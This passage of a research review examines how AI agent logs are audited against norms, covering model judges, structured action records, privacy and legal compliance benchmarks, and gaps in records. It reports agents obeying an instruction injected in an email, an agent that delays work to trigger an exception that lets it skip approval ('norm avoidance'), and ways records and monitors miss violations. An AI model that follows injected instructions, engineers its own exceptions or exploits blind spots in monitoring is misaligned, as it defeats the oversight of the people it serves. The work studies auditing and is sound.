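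*Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a similar failure with accurate server logs. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of the program that graded the runs. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grading system had found. When it was also given the server's audit logs, it still missed all 12 and raised two more false alarms. The grading system found the violations with a program that matched the arguments of tool calls, but the model could not reliably apply the same rule and sometimes rationalised the agent's behaviour. The norm was precise and the facts were available, so better records would probably not have fixed the errors.

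The best results for a judge that sees both come from a very different kind of record. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, condense the log into a latent state, a set of numbers inside a model rather than words or symbols. (The system is unrelated to TRAC.) It works in three steps:

1. A compressor model reads the whole log, followed by 16 learned "query" tokens.
2. The model's internal activations at those 16 positions become the latent state.
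3. A reader model processes the log with the latent state attached and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe.

The system is trained on logs labelled safe or unsafe. A model gives the verdict without a symbolic representation of either the behaviour or the norm.

TRACE was up to 12.6 points more accurate than the strongest alternative. With Qwen3 8B, it scored 91.6 percent on ASSEBench, a collection of agent runs with human safety labels. The same model trained directly on the raw logs scored 80.2 percent. On two other benchmarks, TRACE beat direct training by only 1.6 and 1.0 points.

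When Hong and colleagues replaced the learned query tokens with random ones as a control, accuracy on ASSEBench fell from 91.6 to 70.8 percent, so the gain does not come merely from giving the reader 16 extra positions. In another test, they gave the reader the latent state from a different run with the same label and a similar length, and accuracy on the Pre-Ex-Bench benchmark fell from 92.1 to 82.5 percent.

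The swap tests whether the latent state carries more than a verdict, since the compressor learns from the safety labels and could simply pass its own verdict to the reader. If the state contained only that verdict, a state from another run with the same label should have worked about as well. The 10-point drop suggests that the state also carries information about the particular run. However, the reader remained fairly accurate with the wrong run's state, which is consistent with the state also carrying much of the verdict.

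TRACE therefore shows that a condensed reference beside the log can help a trained judge. It doesn't show that readable action records would do the same, and an auditor can't inspect the latent state to see why the judge flagged a run. The reference also doesn't always reveal who authorised an action. In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email that contained an instruction to send the user's flight details to another address. The agent sent them, and TRACE judged the run safe. A record that linked each action to the person who requested it might have made the problem easier to see.

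Other systems give the judge both a record and the log. In *AgentRx* (2026), the judge is a model that looks for the step that caused a run to fail. It reads the log and a list of violated constraints, each with a step number and supporting evidence, but may override the list if the context suggests otherwise. This protects against false entries, though it also lets the judge dismiss a real violation.

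In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) study organisations in which several agents share work. Their auditor model builds a graph of the agents, tools and documents, then uses the log to inspect the messages and actions. It must cite the steps that support each finding. A program checks that the cited steps exist, and a separate assessment checks that they establish the violation. The graph can therefore guide the search without containing all the evidence.

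### Finding the right norm or precedent

Structured records can also help when an organisation has hundreds of norms and has to decide which ones to show a model judge. A record may make the relevant norms easier to find, which can help the judge even if it never reads the record.

Han, Yeom and Kim (2026) test this in *IREA* with stories about everyday conduct. A story may describe at length how someone stopped contacting a rude friend, while the relevant norm is one abstract sentence about distancing yourself from friends who treat you badly, so the two texts share few words. IREA has GPT-4o mini rewrite each text as a situation and a behaviour. A program then retrieves the norms whose rewritten versions are closest in meaning to the rewritten story. The judge reads the original story and the original wording of those norms, so the extracted structure affects only the search.

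On 1,466 moral dilemmas from a collection called Scruples, the matching norm appeared among the top ten results for 66 percent of the stories, up from 49 percent when the program compared the original texts. Better retrieval also improved the verdicts of Qwen2.5 7B:

| Norm given to the judge | Scruples | NormAd (etiquette in different cultures) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Top result from the original texts | 63.8% | 90.3% |
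| Top result from IREA | 67.9% | 92.9% |
| The matching norm | 79.0% | 95.3% |

On Scruples, ordinary retrieval added 6 points and the restructured texts added another 4. The judge still got about a fifth of the dilemmas wrong even when it had the matching norm. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written each norm for its particular story and could have included the expected judgement, which may have made the task too easy. The gain would be smaller for an auditor whose judge already had a short list of applicable rules.

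*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses structure to retrieve past cases instead of norms. A model labels each agent run with its scenario, type of risk and kind of behaviour, such as "tool misuse". The system groups similar runs and picks a representative from each group. Together, the representatives make up about a tenth of the collection. The model receives the human safety label for each representative and writes an explanation of it. For a new run, the system finds past cases with similar content, then uses the scenario, risk and behaviour labels to choose the best examples for the judge.

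In figures that Hong and colleagues reproduce, AgentAuditor raised the F1 score of a Gemini 2 model on ASSEBench from 65.6 to 91.4, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 65.2 to 74.9. But the baseline judge has no examples, while AgentAuditor's judge is given worked cases whose explanations rest on human labels from the same collection. Those cases can show how the labellers distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Three short labels are also far less detailed than action records. To measure the value of the structure, an experiment would have to compare this system with one that retrieves the same number of labelled cases by the similarity of their raw text.

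Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, structure the policies but not the behaviour. They built knowledge graphs from the EU's AI Act and two sets of guidance on AI risk, then asked five models 42 questions. The models answered with no policy material, with a graph based on a fixed schema of seven entity types and six relations, or with a graph whose types the model was free to invent. Both graphs improved every model's average score, by 0.17 to 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The model-invented types did better than the fixed schema for three of the five models, although one model invented 47 entity types, which made the right facts harder to retrieve.

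Most of the questions were about what the policies require. Eight were about whether a piece of code complied with a clause, which is closer to auditing. On those eight, GPT-5 mini scored 5.0 out of 5 under all three conditions, so the graph could not improve its score. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 4.2 without a graph, 4.7 with the fixed schema and 4.5 with the free one. But models given a graph also received the original policy passages behind it, while models without one received no policy text. The gains may come from having the rules to read, and isolating the effect of the structure would require another condition with the same passages and no graph.

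## What do privacy and legal compliance studies show?

Privacy and legal researchers were recording the facts of a case in fixed fields long before anyone audited AI agents, so they have run more tests of whether this improves verdicts. In their experiments, fixed fields and formal rules often helped small models, usually after training or with help from a stronger model. Models that already reasoned well gained little, and some did worse.

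### Five slots for a flow of information

Most of the privacy studies use contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. On this view, no type of information is private in every setting. What matters is whether it flows in a way that suits the setting, as when a doctor shares test results with a specialist. Five slots describe a flow:

- **Sender:** who passes the information on.
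- **Recipient:** who receives it.
- **Subject:** the person it is about.
- **Information type:** what kind of information it is.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which it passes, such as consent or a medical purpose.

A norm permits or forbids flows whose slots match its own. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GOLDCOIN*, give the example of a doctor who sends a patient's blood test results to another doctor to plan treatment. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, permits this. In the variations below, the subject is always the patient and the information is always the test results. Special exceptions aside, changing one slot can change the verdict:

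| Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | second doctor treating the patient | no signed authorisation | permitted |
| doctor | patient's employer | no signed authorisation | forbidden |
| doctor | patient's employer | signed authorisation | permitted |
| patient's friend | patient's employer | no signed authorisation | HIPAA does not apply |

HIPAA does not apply to the friend because it covers health plans, clearinghouses and care providers, not private individuals. A judge therefore needs to know each person's role as well as their name.

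A filled set of slots is an action record for one type of action, the transfer of information. The transmission principle is the record's normative condition. But no slot records when the transfer happened or what it changed.

Earlier systems required experts to write such norms in formal logic, which took a lot of work. *Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of those systems covered an entire law. Language models made it practical to fill the slots automatically.

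### Testing verdicts with and without the slots

Fan and colleagues trained four small models to judge cases under HIPAA, using a story that GPT-4 wrote for each of 309 norms. The models learned to fill in eleven slots, cite the relevant rule and then decide whether HIPAA permitted the flow of information. The slots described only the behaviour, including each person's role and details such as who had consented. The norms themselves stayed in legal English.

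The test used 107 US court cases, 20 of which involved a forbidden flow. To isolate the effect of slot-filling, Fan and colleagues also trained and tested the models without it. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for permitted and forbidden cases, which gives the two groups equal weight even though forbidden cases are rarer.

| Model | Trained, no slots | Trained, with slots | Untrained, direct verdict | Untrained, slots and rule first |
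|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 53.4 | 58.6 | 40.8 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 59.6 | 47.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.7 | 64.8 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

Filling the slots raised every trained model's score by 3 to 6 points and improved the models' accuracy at finding the right rule by 5 to 9 points. This is the clearest evidence from the privacy studies that extraction itself can improve a model's verdicts, although with 20 forbidden cases, one answer changes recall by 5 points. Untrained models gained nothing on average from filling the slots and citing a rule before giving a verdict.

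The same instructions made GPT-4 stricter. It caught 15 of the 20 forbidden flows, up from 9, but wrongly flagged 22 of the 87 permitted ones, up from 12. Its accuracy fell from 78.5 to 74.8 percent, though an auditor might accept ten more false alarms to catch six more violations. ChatGPT became more lenient, catching 9 forbidden flows instead of 11. Because the instructions also asked for the rule, the slots may not be the only cause of these changes.

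*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the slots from both training and legal text. The researchers collected more than 6,000 cases under HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and other laws. GPT-4o split each case into single flows and filled the slots. Three of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with at least 90 percent of the entries for each law.

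The judge models then received the case alone, the case with its slots, or the case with its slots and the applicable law. Adding the slots raised accuracy, especially on the HIPAA cases and on a set from the American Civil Liberties Union, and adding the law raised it further. The slots helped without any training or retrieval, but GPT-4o had already filled them in, and the judges could still read the case. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-4o's better reading, since several of the judges were much smaller models.

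Perfect labels helped the model judges less in the TRAC experiments, perhaps because those norms depended on the order of many events. A privacy verdict often depends on who sent what to whom, so stating those facts explicitly can settle much of the question.

The judges might have struggled to fill the slots themselves. Li, Hu and colleagues gave five models multiple-choice questions about the slots, such as who the sender was. Depending on the law, the models averaged 88 to 92 percent when the wrong options were very different from the right one, and 55 to 67 percent when the options were close in meaning. An extractor has to make the harder kind of choice, between close options, whenever a norm distinguishes between similar roles.

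### Using slots for search and training

*Privacy Checklist* uses the slots only to find the relevant law. GPT-4 put 263 HIPAA norms into slots, and two of the researchers and a law student checked them. For each new case, a model extracts the people's roles and a program looks for norms with similar roles. A model judge then reads the original case and the text of those norms to reach a verdict.

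Li, Fan and colleagues compared this slot-based search with one that used no slots, in which a model explained the case in legal terms and a program looked for norms with matching words. They tested six models on the court cases from *GOLDCOIN*, plus 107 cases to which HIPAA did not apply. Average accuracy was 80.3 percent with slots and 80.4 percent without. Qwen2 7B did 12 points better with slots, but GLM-4 9B did 6 points worse.

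Without retrieved law, the models averaged 74.1 percent when they planned their own analysis and 73.4 percent when told to consider the information, the recipient's authority and the patient's consent. The gain from retrieval may therefore come from the added legal text rather than from slot extraction, and the study has no comparison that separates their effects.

The models remained weak on forbidden cases. Li, Fan and colleagues examined these cases and found that models tended to assume unmentioned conditions had been met. An explicitly empty consent slot might discourage this assumption, provided the judge treats the slot as unknown.

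In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenThinker 7B on about 5,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about a case from *PrivaCI-Bench*. Each example contained the reasoning, then the filled slots, then the verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct verdicts. The norms stayed in ordinary language, and the model judged the cases.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Correct answers about slots |
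|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| OpenThinker 7B, built on Qwen2.5 7B | 79.7% | 60.7% |
| OpenThinker after training on legal examples | 87.4% | 71.8% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 75.3% |

The reported gain of 17.6 points is relative to Qwen2.5 7B. The gain over OpenThinker, the model used as the starting point for training, is 8.6 points. Reinforcement learning contributed only 0.9 points, mostly from HIPAA, where the improvement corresponds to one more correct answer out of 43.

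Hu and colleagues tested different combinations of training stages but never removed the slots, so their study does not isolate the effect of slot extraction. The slots also came after the reasoning, so the model may have been summarising analysis it had already done. Accurate verdicts also do not seem to require accurate answers about slots. OpenThinker gave more correct verdicts than Qwen2.5 but answered far fewer slot questions correctly.

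### Turning the law into a program

Legal researchers have formalised the law as well as the facts. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) tested a system called SOLAR on US tax cases. Several model agents, each with its own task, first turn the statutes into a vocabulary, logical rules and a program that calculates tax. For each case, a model records the facts in this vocabulary, a logic solver derives further facts, and the program calculates the answer.

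In one case, Alice's husband has died and she keeps a home for their son. The model records these facts, and the solver derives that she is a "surviving spouse", so the program applies the rates for married couples. It subtracts the $24,000 standard deduction from her income of $236,422 and calculates a tax of about $62,000. An expert can check each step separately.

Across 96 cases, models without built-in reasoning averaged 18.8 percent when they answered directly, 58.3 percent when they wrote code for each case and 76.4 percent with SOLAR. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the right amount. The SOLAR average leaves out two models that couldn't produce the required output format. The benefit varied greatly between models:

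| Model | Direct answer | Code for each case | SOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.9% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.6% | 22.5% | 82.3% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 91.7% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | 82.3% | 96.9% | 77.1% |

SOLAR barely improved GPT-4.1 mini's results over writing code, but it greatly improved DeepSeek V3's. Both reasoning models did worse with SOLAR than when they answered directly. All the models used the same formalisation of the law, which the reasoning model o1 had written in advance, so the weaker models benefited from o1's interpretation. The experiment doesn't test whether the structured facts would help if a model gave the final answer.

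A fixed vocabulary can also make a strong model less accurate. SOLAR's vocabulary had no term for itemised deductions, so the records omitted deductions plainly stated in the case, and the program overestimated the tax. In joint tax cases, a record might list a person as married and filing jointly but omit the link between the spouses that the program needed to add their incomes. A model answering directly could still use the facts in the text.

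*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) turns each legal provision into code with two main conditions: whether the provision applies and whether the conduct complies. The code can also change how other provisions apply, which allows for exceptions. GPT-5 writes the code and a list of yes-or-no questions about the facts, then checks and revises the code for up to ten rounds. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, adapts the questions to each case and answers them. A program reports a violation if a provision applies and the conduct doesn't comply.

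Code-as-Auditor splits each question into who acted, what they did, when and where. In one Korean case, an agency gave facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but didn't list those companies on its website until October 2021. A model that judged the case directly concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the list. The law required the list to be available at any time, so the 16-month delay was a violation. Code-as-Auditor found the violation by checking the timing separately.

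Kim and colleagues compared several ways of structuring the problem. GPT-5 wrote all the structured forms, and Qwen2.5 7B did the rest. They used *PrivaCI-Bench* cases for the EU laws and 406 official decisions for Korea's privacy law. A correct answer had to name the provision that was violated. The table shows recall, then F1:

| Method | EU AI Act | GDPR | Korean privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
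| Direct judging | 96.0 / 46.0 | 72.8 / 43.5 | 87.5 / 29.4 |
| Five slots | 87.4 / 77.3 | 55.9 / 57.8 | 27.6 / 31.7 |
| First-order logic | 82.9 / 87.6 | 54.2 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 84.5 / 90.7 | 74.7 / 61.2 | 80.0 / 55.3 |

Qwen reported far too many violations when it judged directly. Its figures for the Korean law imply that fewer than one in five of its reports were correct. The five slots reduced false alarms, but on the Korean law they also cut recall from 87.5 to 27.6 percent. One likely reason is that the law contains many duties about notices, deadlines and required forms, which slots that describe a single flow don't capture. Code-as-Auditor kept most of the recall and had the highest F1 under all three laws.

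The program relied on both the formal rules and questions suited to the case. When Kim and colleagues removed the step that adapts the questions, recall on the Korean law fell by 38 points. Removing the code structure reduced F1 by 31 points. More rounds of revision didn't always help, since F1 was 16 points lower after fourteen rounds than after ten.

Kim and colleagues also compared the system with stronger models on US telemarketing rules and tax law. With the system, Qwen's accuracy rose from 44.6 to 92.0 percent on telemarketing and from 40.3 to 82.7 percent on tax. The best scores from models answering directly were 90.7 percent for GPT-5 on telemarketing and 81.3 percent for GPT-5 mini on tax. Qwen's small leads are close to or within the variation between runs, so GPT-5's code can make a small model about as accurate as GPT-5. GPT-5 never answered the checklist, so the results don't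 show whether the code would help a strong model.

If a case doesn't establish that a condition was broken, the program doesn't report a violation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't distinguish between a fact the case omits and one the small model missed. An auditor with the full log could at least look up the answers to the unanswered questions.

### From legal cases to agent trajectories

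In most of these studies, someone had already selected the relevant facts. The cases in *PrivaCI-Bench* average about 100 words, far less than a typical agent log. The court cases in *GOLDCOIN* were longer, at about 310 words, but GPT-4 had rewritten them with instructions to make the slots obvious. The Korean cases were GPT-5's summaries of officials' decisions. Kim and colleagues warn that such summaries may remove distractions and buried facts. These studies therefore test how well models use facts more than their ability to find them.

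Selecting short cases could bias the comparison in either direction. Short cases make slots easier to fill, which favours extraction. They also make direct judging easier, so they may hide a benefit that records would have for long logs.

Privacy researchers also had a settled theory that specified which slots to use. The theory should transfer well to norms about disclosure, such as a ban on emailing customer data to outsiders. It helps little with a norm that requires a coding agent to delete a secret key after use, because the violation is a missing action, not a flow of information. The low recall on Korean law suggests that an auditor who forced such norms into the wrong schema could also get low recall.

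Even for disclosure, an agent's log can contain many flows. An agent might read a medical letter, pass it to another agent, send part of it to a search tool and then email a summary. Each transfer has its own recipient and may need its own permission. An extractor would have to separate these flows, as GPT-4o did for *PrivaCI-Bench*, and track information the agent had reworded.

Agent logs have an advantage over legal stories because a tool call often records the exact address, content and time of a message. But the call may not show whether the address belongs to the patient's doctor or employer, which a court case would normally make clear.

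*PrivacyLens* (2024) could be used to test extraction on material closer to agent logs. It starts with five filled slots that describe a privacy violation, expands them into a more detailed story, and then builds an agent trajectory in a simulated environment. The stories cannot include words that give away the violation, such as "sensitive" or "confidential". Because the slots come first, researchers could ask an extractor to recover them from the trajectory and check its answers. They could then compare a judge's verdicts from the extracted and the original slots to measure how much extraction errors reduce accuracy.

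## What can a correct record leave out?

An extractor can fill every slot correctly and still leave out the fact that decides the verdict. Suppose Dan, a company's office manager, tells its bookkeeping agent to send $4,000 from the company's bank account to account 88, and it does. The record correctly gives the amount, the time, both accounts and the bank's confirmation. It leaves out that account 88 is Dan's, that he had no right to the money, and whether the agent could have known either fact. Checking the record against the log for errors would find none.

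### One act, several true descriptions

Philosophers of action know this as a problem of description. The standard example comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", quoted in *Actions* (2010). A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. For Davidson, the man has done only one thing, "of which four descriptions have been given".

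Anyone who confuses the act with one of its descriptions will overlook the others, as Hornsby explains in discussing Davidson's terminology. A schema with a single slot for the action type invites this mistake, because it keeps one description and drops the rest. In Dan's case, an extractor could choose among at least four true ones. Suppose a rule checker then applies the norm "an agent must not take part in theft":

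| Action type in the record | Result |
|---|---|
| bank transfer | no violation |
| payment to an employee | no violation |
| payment without a second approval | no violation of this norm, though perhaps of another |
| theft | violation |

The act and the norm are the same in every row. A model judge would be in a similar position. If it saw only "bank transfer", it would have little reason to suspect theft, and if it saw "theft", it would have little left to decide. Either way, the extractor has decided the verdict while appearing only to report facts. Telling the extractor to avoid judgemental words doesn't solve this, because a neutral term like "bank transfer" makes the act look routine.

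The number of entries matters too. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, held that each description picks out a separate action. An extractor that worked this way might record Dan's payment three times, which would appear to break a limit of one payment a day. Giving the event one node with several types attached keeps the count correct.

The same device makes it easy to add slots, because each participant or circumstance gets its own role. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum (2023) describe this in *Notes to Action* as the prevailing way to write action sentences in logic. An auditor who uses it can add "account owner" to the schema without rewriting the existing records. The effort goes into looking up the owner of every account to fill the slot, and into guessing which slots future norms will need.

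### Keeping the label out of the record

Another remedy is to record plainer facts and leave the label to an explicit rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, separates two kinds of norm. Regulative norms oblige, permit or forbid. Constitutive norms determine what counts as what, and have the form

C(A, B | Y): in context Y, A counts as B.

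For example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. In the philosopher John Searle's terms, leaving with the unpaid item is a brute fact and stealing it is an institutional fact.

Dan's case would then have three parts:

1. **Record:** at Dan's request, the agent sent $4,000 of company money to an account that Dan owns.
2. **Constitutive norm:** taking company money counts as theft if the person who takes it knows that he isn't entitled to it.
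3. **Regulative norm:** an agent must not take part in theft.

Anyone who disputes the verdict can now point to the part that seems wrong, and the company can change its definition of theft without extracting the records again. But someone has to write a constitutive norm for every label that the rules use, and each norm requires more facts. The shop's record must include the person's role, for example, and Dan's must include his entitlement. Long chains of such norms also become hard to design, so Alcaraz advises designers to generate as many basic facts as they can and to reach each conclusion in a single "counts as" step.

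Where to draw the line between the two kinds of fact is partly a choice. "Payment" and "refund" also describe institutional facts, since they depend on rules about money and contracts. An auditor has to use some institutional labels but can avoid those that already decide whether the agent broke the norm.

### Intention, knowledge and authority

What Dan knew partly determines whether his payment was theft, and what the agent knew determines whether it knowingly took part. Hunter's *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* notes that Davidson accepted G. E. M. Anscombe's view that an act can be intentional under one description but not under another. The man in the example turned on the light intentionally but did not intentionally alert the prowler. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* summarise Davidson's account of a reason for acting as a favourable attitude towards some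 kind of action, combined with a belief that this act is of that kind. The man wanted to light the room and believed that flipping the switch would do it, but he had no belief about a prowler.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a folder named "old_exports", which held the only copy of a customer's files. "Deleted a folder" and "destroyed a customer's files" are both correct descriptions of this action. If the norm forbids destroying customer data, the record only needs to add what the folder contained. If the norm forbids doing so *knowingly*, the auditor also has to find out what information the agent had.

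A reader can answer part of that question from the log. If the agent listed the folder's contents at step 12 and deleted the folder at step 15, it had received the information before it acted. A slot for what the agent had received, with a source link to step 12, can be filled without guessing at the agent's state of mind. A slot for intention is riskier because the extractor would have to infer the intention from the agent's recorded reasoning or conduct, and the inference would appear beside the time stamp as if it were equally certain. Such entries should at least be marked as inferences, and the slot should allow "unknown" as a value.

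A correct record can also leave out whether an action was authorised. Suppose an office agent shares a folder of contracts with an outside lawyer. This is ordinary work if the folder's owner asked for it, and a breach if the instruction came from an email that the lawyer sent. A "requested by" slot, linked to the instruction, easily distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show whether the person who asked had the right to. The owner may have given permission by telephone a month earlier. If the log doesn't mention that call, the "authorised by" entry should be "unknown", and someone has to ask the owner. When there are many such entries, the audit consists largely of these enquiries.

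### What the agent wrote, and what it failed to do

A debt-collection agent sends a customer the message "Pay by Friday or your employer will hear about it." The record lists a payment reminder, its recipient and its time. These details are correct, but they omit the threat. The extractor could add "tone: threatening", but that again puts a judgement in the record. Copying or linking to the wording preserves the evidence, but a person or a model then has to read it, so extraction saves less effort.

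In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much a program can check without reading any words. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. The agent sees the scene, receives an ordinary goal and chooses from a fixed list of actions, so its behaviour is already in structured form. Each task has a norm that the instructions don't mention, and the researchers wrote explicit criteria for following it. A program applies the criteria that depend on actions and states. Four of the tasks have criteria that depend on what the agent said, and GPT-4o mini applies those.

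| Norm | What the check looks at | Verdict from |
|---|---|---|
| Use the crosswalk | the agent's path across the road | program |
| Go up to someone before talking to them | the distance when the agent speaks | program |
| Turn off the tap | the tap's final state | program |
| Put the mop back | the mop's final position | program |
| Offer an elderly companion the seat first | the words of the offer, and who sits first | model, for the words |

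The offer of a seat is the clearest case of a norm that can only be judged by interpreting the agent's words. In the other three language tasks, the criterion for the norm concerns actions, such as whom the agent approached or whether it picked anything up, and the words seem to matter mainly for whether the agent achieved its goal. The model's scores matched those of a human annotator on 238 of 240 outputs, though the annotator could see which system had produced each one. That is good agreement, but on narrow questions about short utterances, so it is little evidence of whether a model can recognise a veiled threat.

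Some of the criteria are simpler than the norms they stand for. In one task, a person is in the way of a toy that the agent wants, and the norm is to speak politely to that person before going to the toy. The program checks only that the agent spoke first, not what it said, so an insult would pass. In another task, the norm is not to touch a friend's belongings without permission, but the criterion forbids picking up anything, even with permission. An agent that asked for a drink and was told to help itself would fail for taking one.

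Omissions are hard to see because a list of actions has no entries for actions that never happened. When Zhao and colleagues gave three leading models no reminder of the norm, the models cleaned the floor in 62.7 percent of 150 trials and never put the mop back. The entries "took the mop" and "mopped the floor" are both true, and neither indicates a problem. The program finds the violation because the simulator records where the mop ended up. Few real logs end with an inventory of the agent's surroundings, so an auditor would need a separate record of the final state or a running list of unfinished duties.

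A duty can also begin with something the agent only read. Suppose a customer asks a gas company's support agent to change an address and mentions a smell of gas in the hallway. The agent changes the address and sends a confirmation but does nothing about the smell, so a complete record of its actions doesn't mention it. To catch this omission, the extractor must also record incoming facts that could create a duty, which means it has to know the norms in advance or keep nearly everything the customer wrote.

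### Harmless acts that add up, and words like "reasonable"

Over three weeks, an employee asks an office agent where a colleague sits, when she usually leaves, where she parks and which evening she is working late. The company allows each lookup, and each run produces a correct record, but together the four records suggest that someone is following her.

A program can easily add up payments once a company has set a limit. A pattern that involves two employees and spans several runs is harder to find, especially if nobody has defined it in advance. An auditor would have to keep records for weeks, recognise the same two people in all of them and search for suspicious combinations. The stored records would become a detailed file on both employees. A wider search would also turn up more innocent coincidences, and someone would have to examine each one.

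Even within one run, a correct record can leave out facts needed to apply a vague standard. Suppose an agent must make a "reasonable effort" to reach a customer before it closes her account. The record lists two emails and no reply. The log shows that the agent sent both at three in the morning, ten minutes apart, and that the customer had written earlier that she would be in hospital until Monday.

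If the company replaced "reasonable effort" with "two messages at least two days apart", a program could check compliance, but the norm would be different. An agent could satisfy the new norm with two useless emails but not with one successful phone call. If the company keeps the original wording, the record should include the facts that people usually weigh, such as the timing, the means of contact and what the agent had been told.

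A model judge could also go back to the raw log, although access to both the record and the log has not reliably made verdicts more accurate. The judge would have to read the trajectory again, and it needs some reason to do so. A slot marked "unknown" is a reason to check, but a complete entry for two emails gives no sign that anything is missing. An organisation could require the judge to open the log whenever a norm contains a word like "reasonable", which would limit the extra reading to those norms.

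### Why lists of preconditions and effects never end

A more detailed schema helps, but no schema can list everything that an action depends on or changes. Researchers who formalise reasoning about actions divide this difficulty into three problems.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition that an action requires. In the standard example, a car has fuel and a charged battery but won't start because someone has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. Permissions have the same problem. A company may let its agent email any customer who has agreed to receive offers, without having considered a customer who has died or one whom a court has barred the company from contacting. A record in which every listed condition is true therefore doesn't prove that the action was permitted. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues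 that constraints can cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments.

The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. Suppose an IT agent deletes the account of an employee who has left. The record correctly lists the effect that the account no longer exists. But the monthly payroll program ran under that account, so nobody gets paid, and the record doesn't show that the agent broke a norm against interrupting payroll. A checker could derive the missing effect from a further rule, "a scheduled program stops when its owner's account is deleted", but someone would have to model the company's systems in that much detail and keep the model up to date.

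The frame problem is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. STRIPS avoids listing these facts for every action by assuming that any fact not mentioned in an action's description stays the same. If an agent confirms at 9:00 that a contractor has security clearance and sends him a restricted file at 16:00, then under this assumption he still has clearance at 16:00.

That assumption doesn't account for events outside the log. If the security office withdrew the clearance at noon, the reconstructed state would still show it as valid at 16:00. An auditor could give such facts an expiry time, so that "cleared" becomes "unknown" after an hour unless the agent checks again. A shorter expiry time catches more changes but leaves more verdicts undecided.

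### Exceptions that defeat a norm

Because nobody can write every exception in advance, it helps to have a format in which people can add them one at a time. Alcaraz does this with arguments that attack one another. One of his norms forbids a vehicle to stop on the road. The arguments around it include these:

- "The vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm, because taxis have to let passengers in and out.
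- "The taxi is not in service" attacks the taxi argument.
- "There is a parking space nearby" also attacks the taxi argument.

A program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It rejects whatever those arguments attack, then repeats the process with the arguments that remain. Suppose a taxi in service stops on the road beside a nearly empty car park. One argument exempts the taxi from the norm, and another attacks that exemption because of the car park. Nothing attacks the second argument, so the program accepts it, rejects the exemption and finds a violation. Without the car park, the exemption would stand. The behaviour and the norms are both in structured form, but the facts come from a simulated grid in which the taxi learns to drive, so the work doesn't test extraction.

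A record such as "vehicle 12 stopped on the road for 40 seconds" contains none of the facts that these arguments depend on. Alcaraz allows a fact to be true, false or undefined, where "undefined" is a formal version of the "unknown" value. An undefined fact can still decide a case. If nothing establishes that the taxi is in service, the program may use the argument that it is not, and the taxi loses its exemption. For each exception, the checker's designer has to decide whether an unknown fact should count for or against the agent.

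An agent can also bring about its own exception. Alcaraz imagines a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, falls behind and then speeds. The record shows that the tram was late, so the exception applies. He calls this norm avoidance, and his test for it looks at what else the agent could have done. Let D(s, a) be a learned estimate, between −1 and 0, of whether the norm will be defeated after action a in situation s, where −1 means that it will. The agent is responsible for the defeat if some other available action x has

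D(s, x) > D(s, a).

Leaving on time was such an action. An ordinary action record contains only what the agent did, so an auditor would have to reconstruct what else the agent could have done. The purpose of the delay may also matter. At a very busy stop, picking up the waiting passengers could be a legitimate goal in itself.

Office agents could do the same. Suppose a refund agent needs a manager's approval unless a request has been waiting for more than 24 hours. If the agent leaves a request untouched for 25 hours and then pays, the record of the payment will look compliant. A slot for how the exception arose, linked to the earlier steps, would expose the delay, but the extractor would then have to search back through the log every time an agent relied on an exception.

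### Violations with a good reason

In Alcaraz's system, an exception means that there was no violation. Slavkovik and colleagues prefer to record the violation and then ask whether the agent had a good reason for it. They compare two driverless taxis that exceed a limit of 50 km/h. One wants to arrive sooner, and the other has a passenger with a medical emergency. The speed, the place and the broken rule could be identical in both records. Detecting violations, as He and colleagues did with language models, is therefore not enough to hold agents accountable. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish five cases:

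| Case | What the agent offers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | an excuse, such as not knowing the norm | a milder penalty and clearer information |
| Direct disobedience | no accepted justification | a penalty and perhaps better monitoring |
| Exception | a justification, such as an emergency | a recorded breach with the penalty waived |
| Civil disobedience | an open argument for changing the norm | a penalty and a review of the norm |
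| Trolling | nothing, because it wants the penalty | a penalty and no influence on the review |

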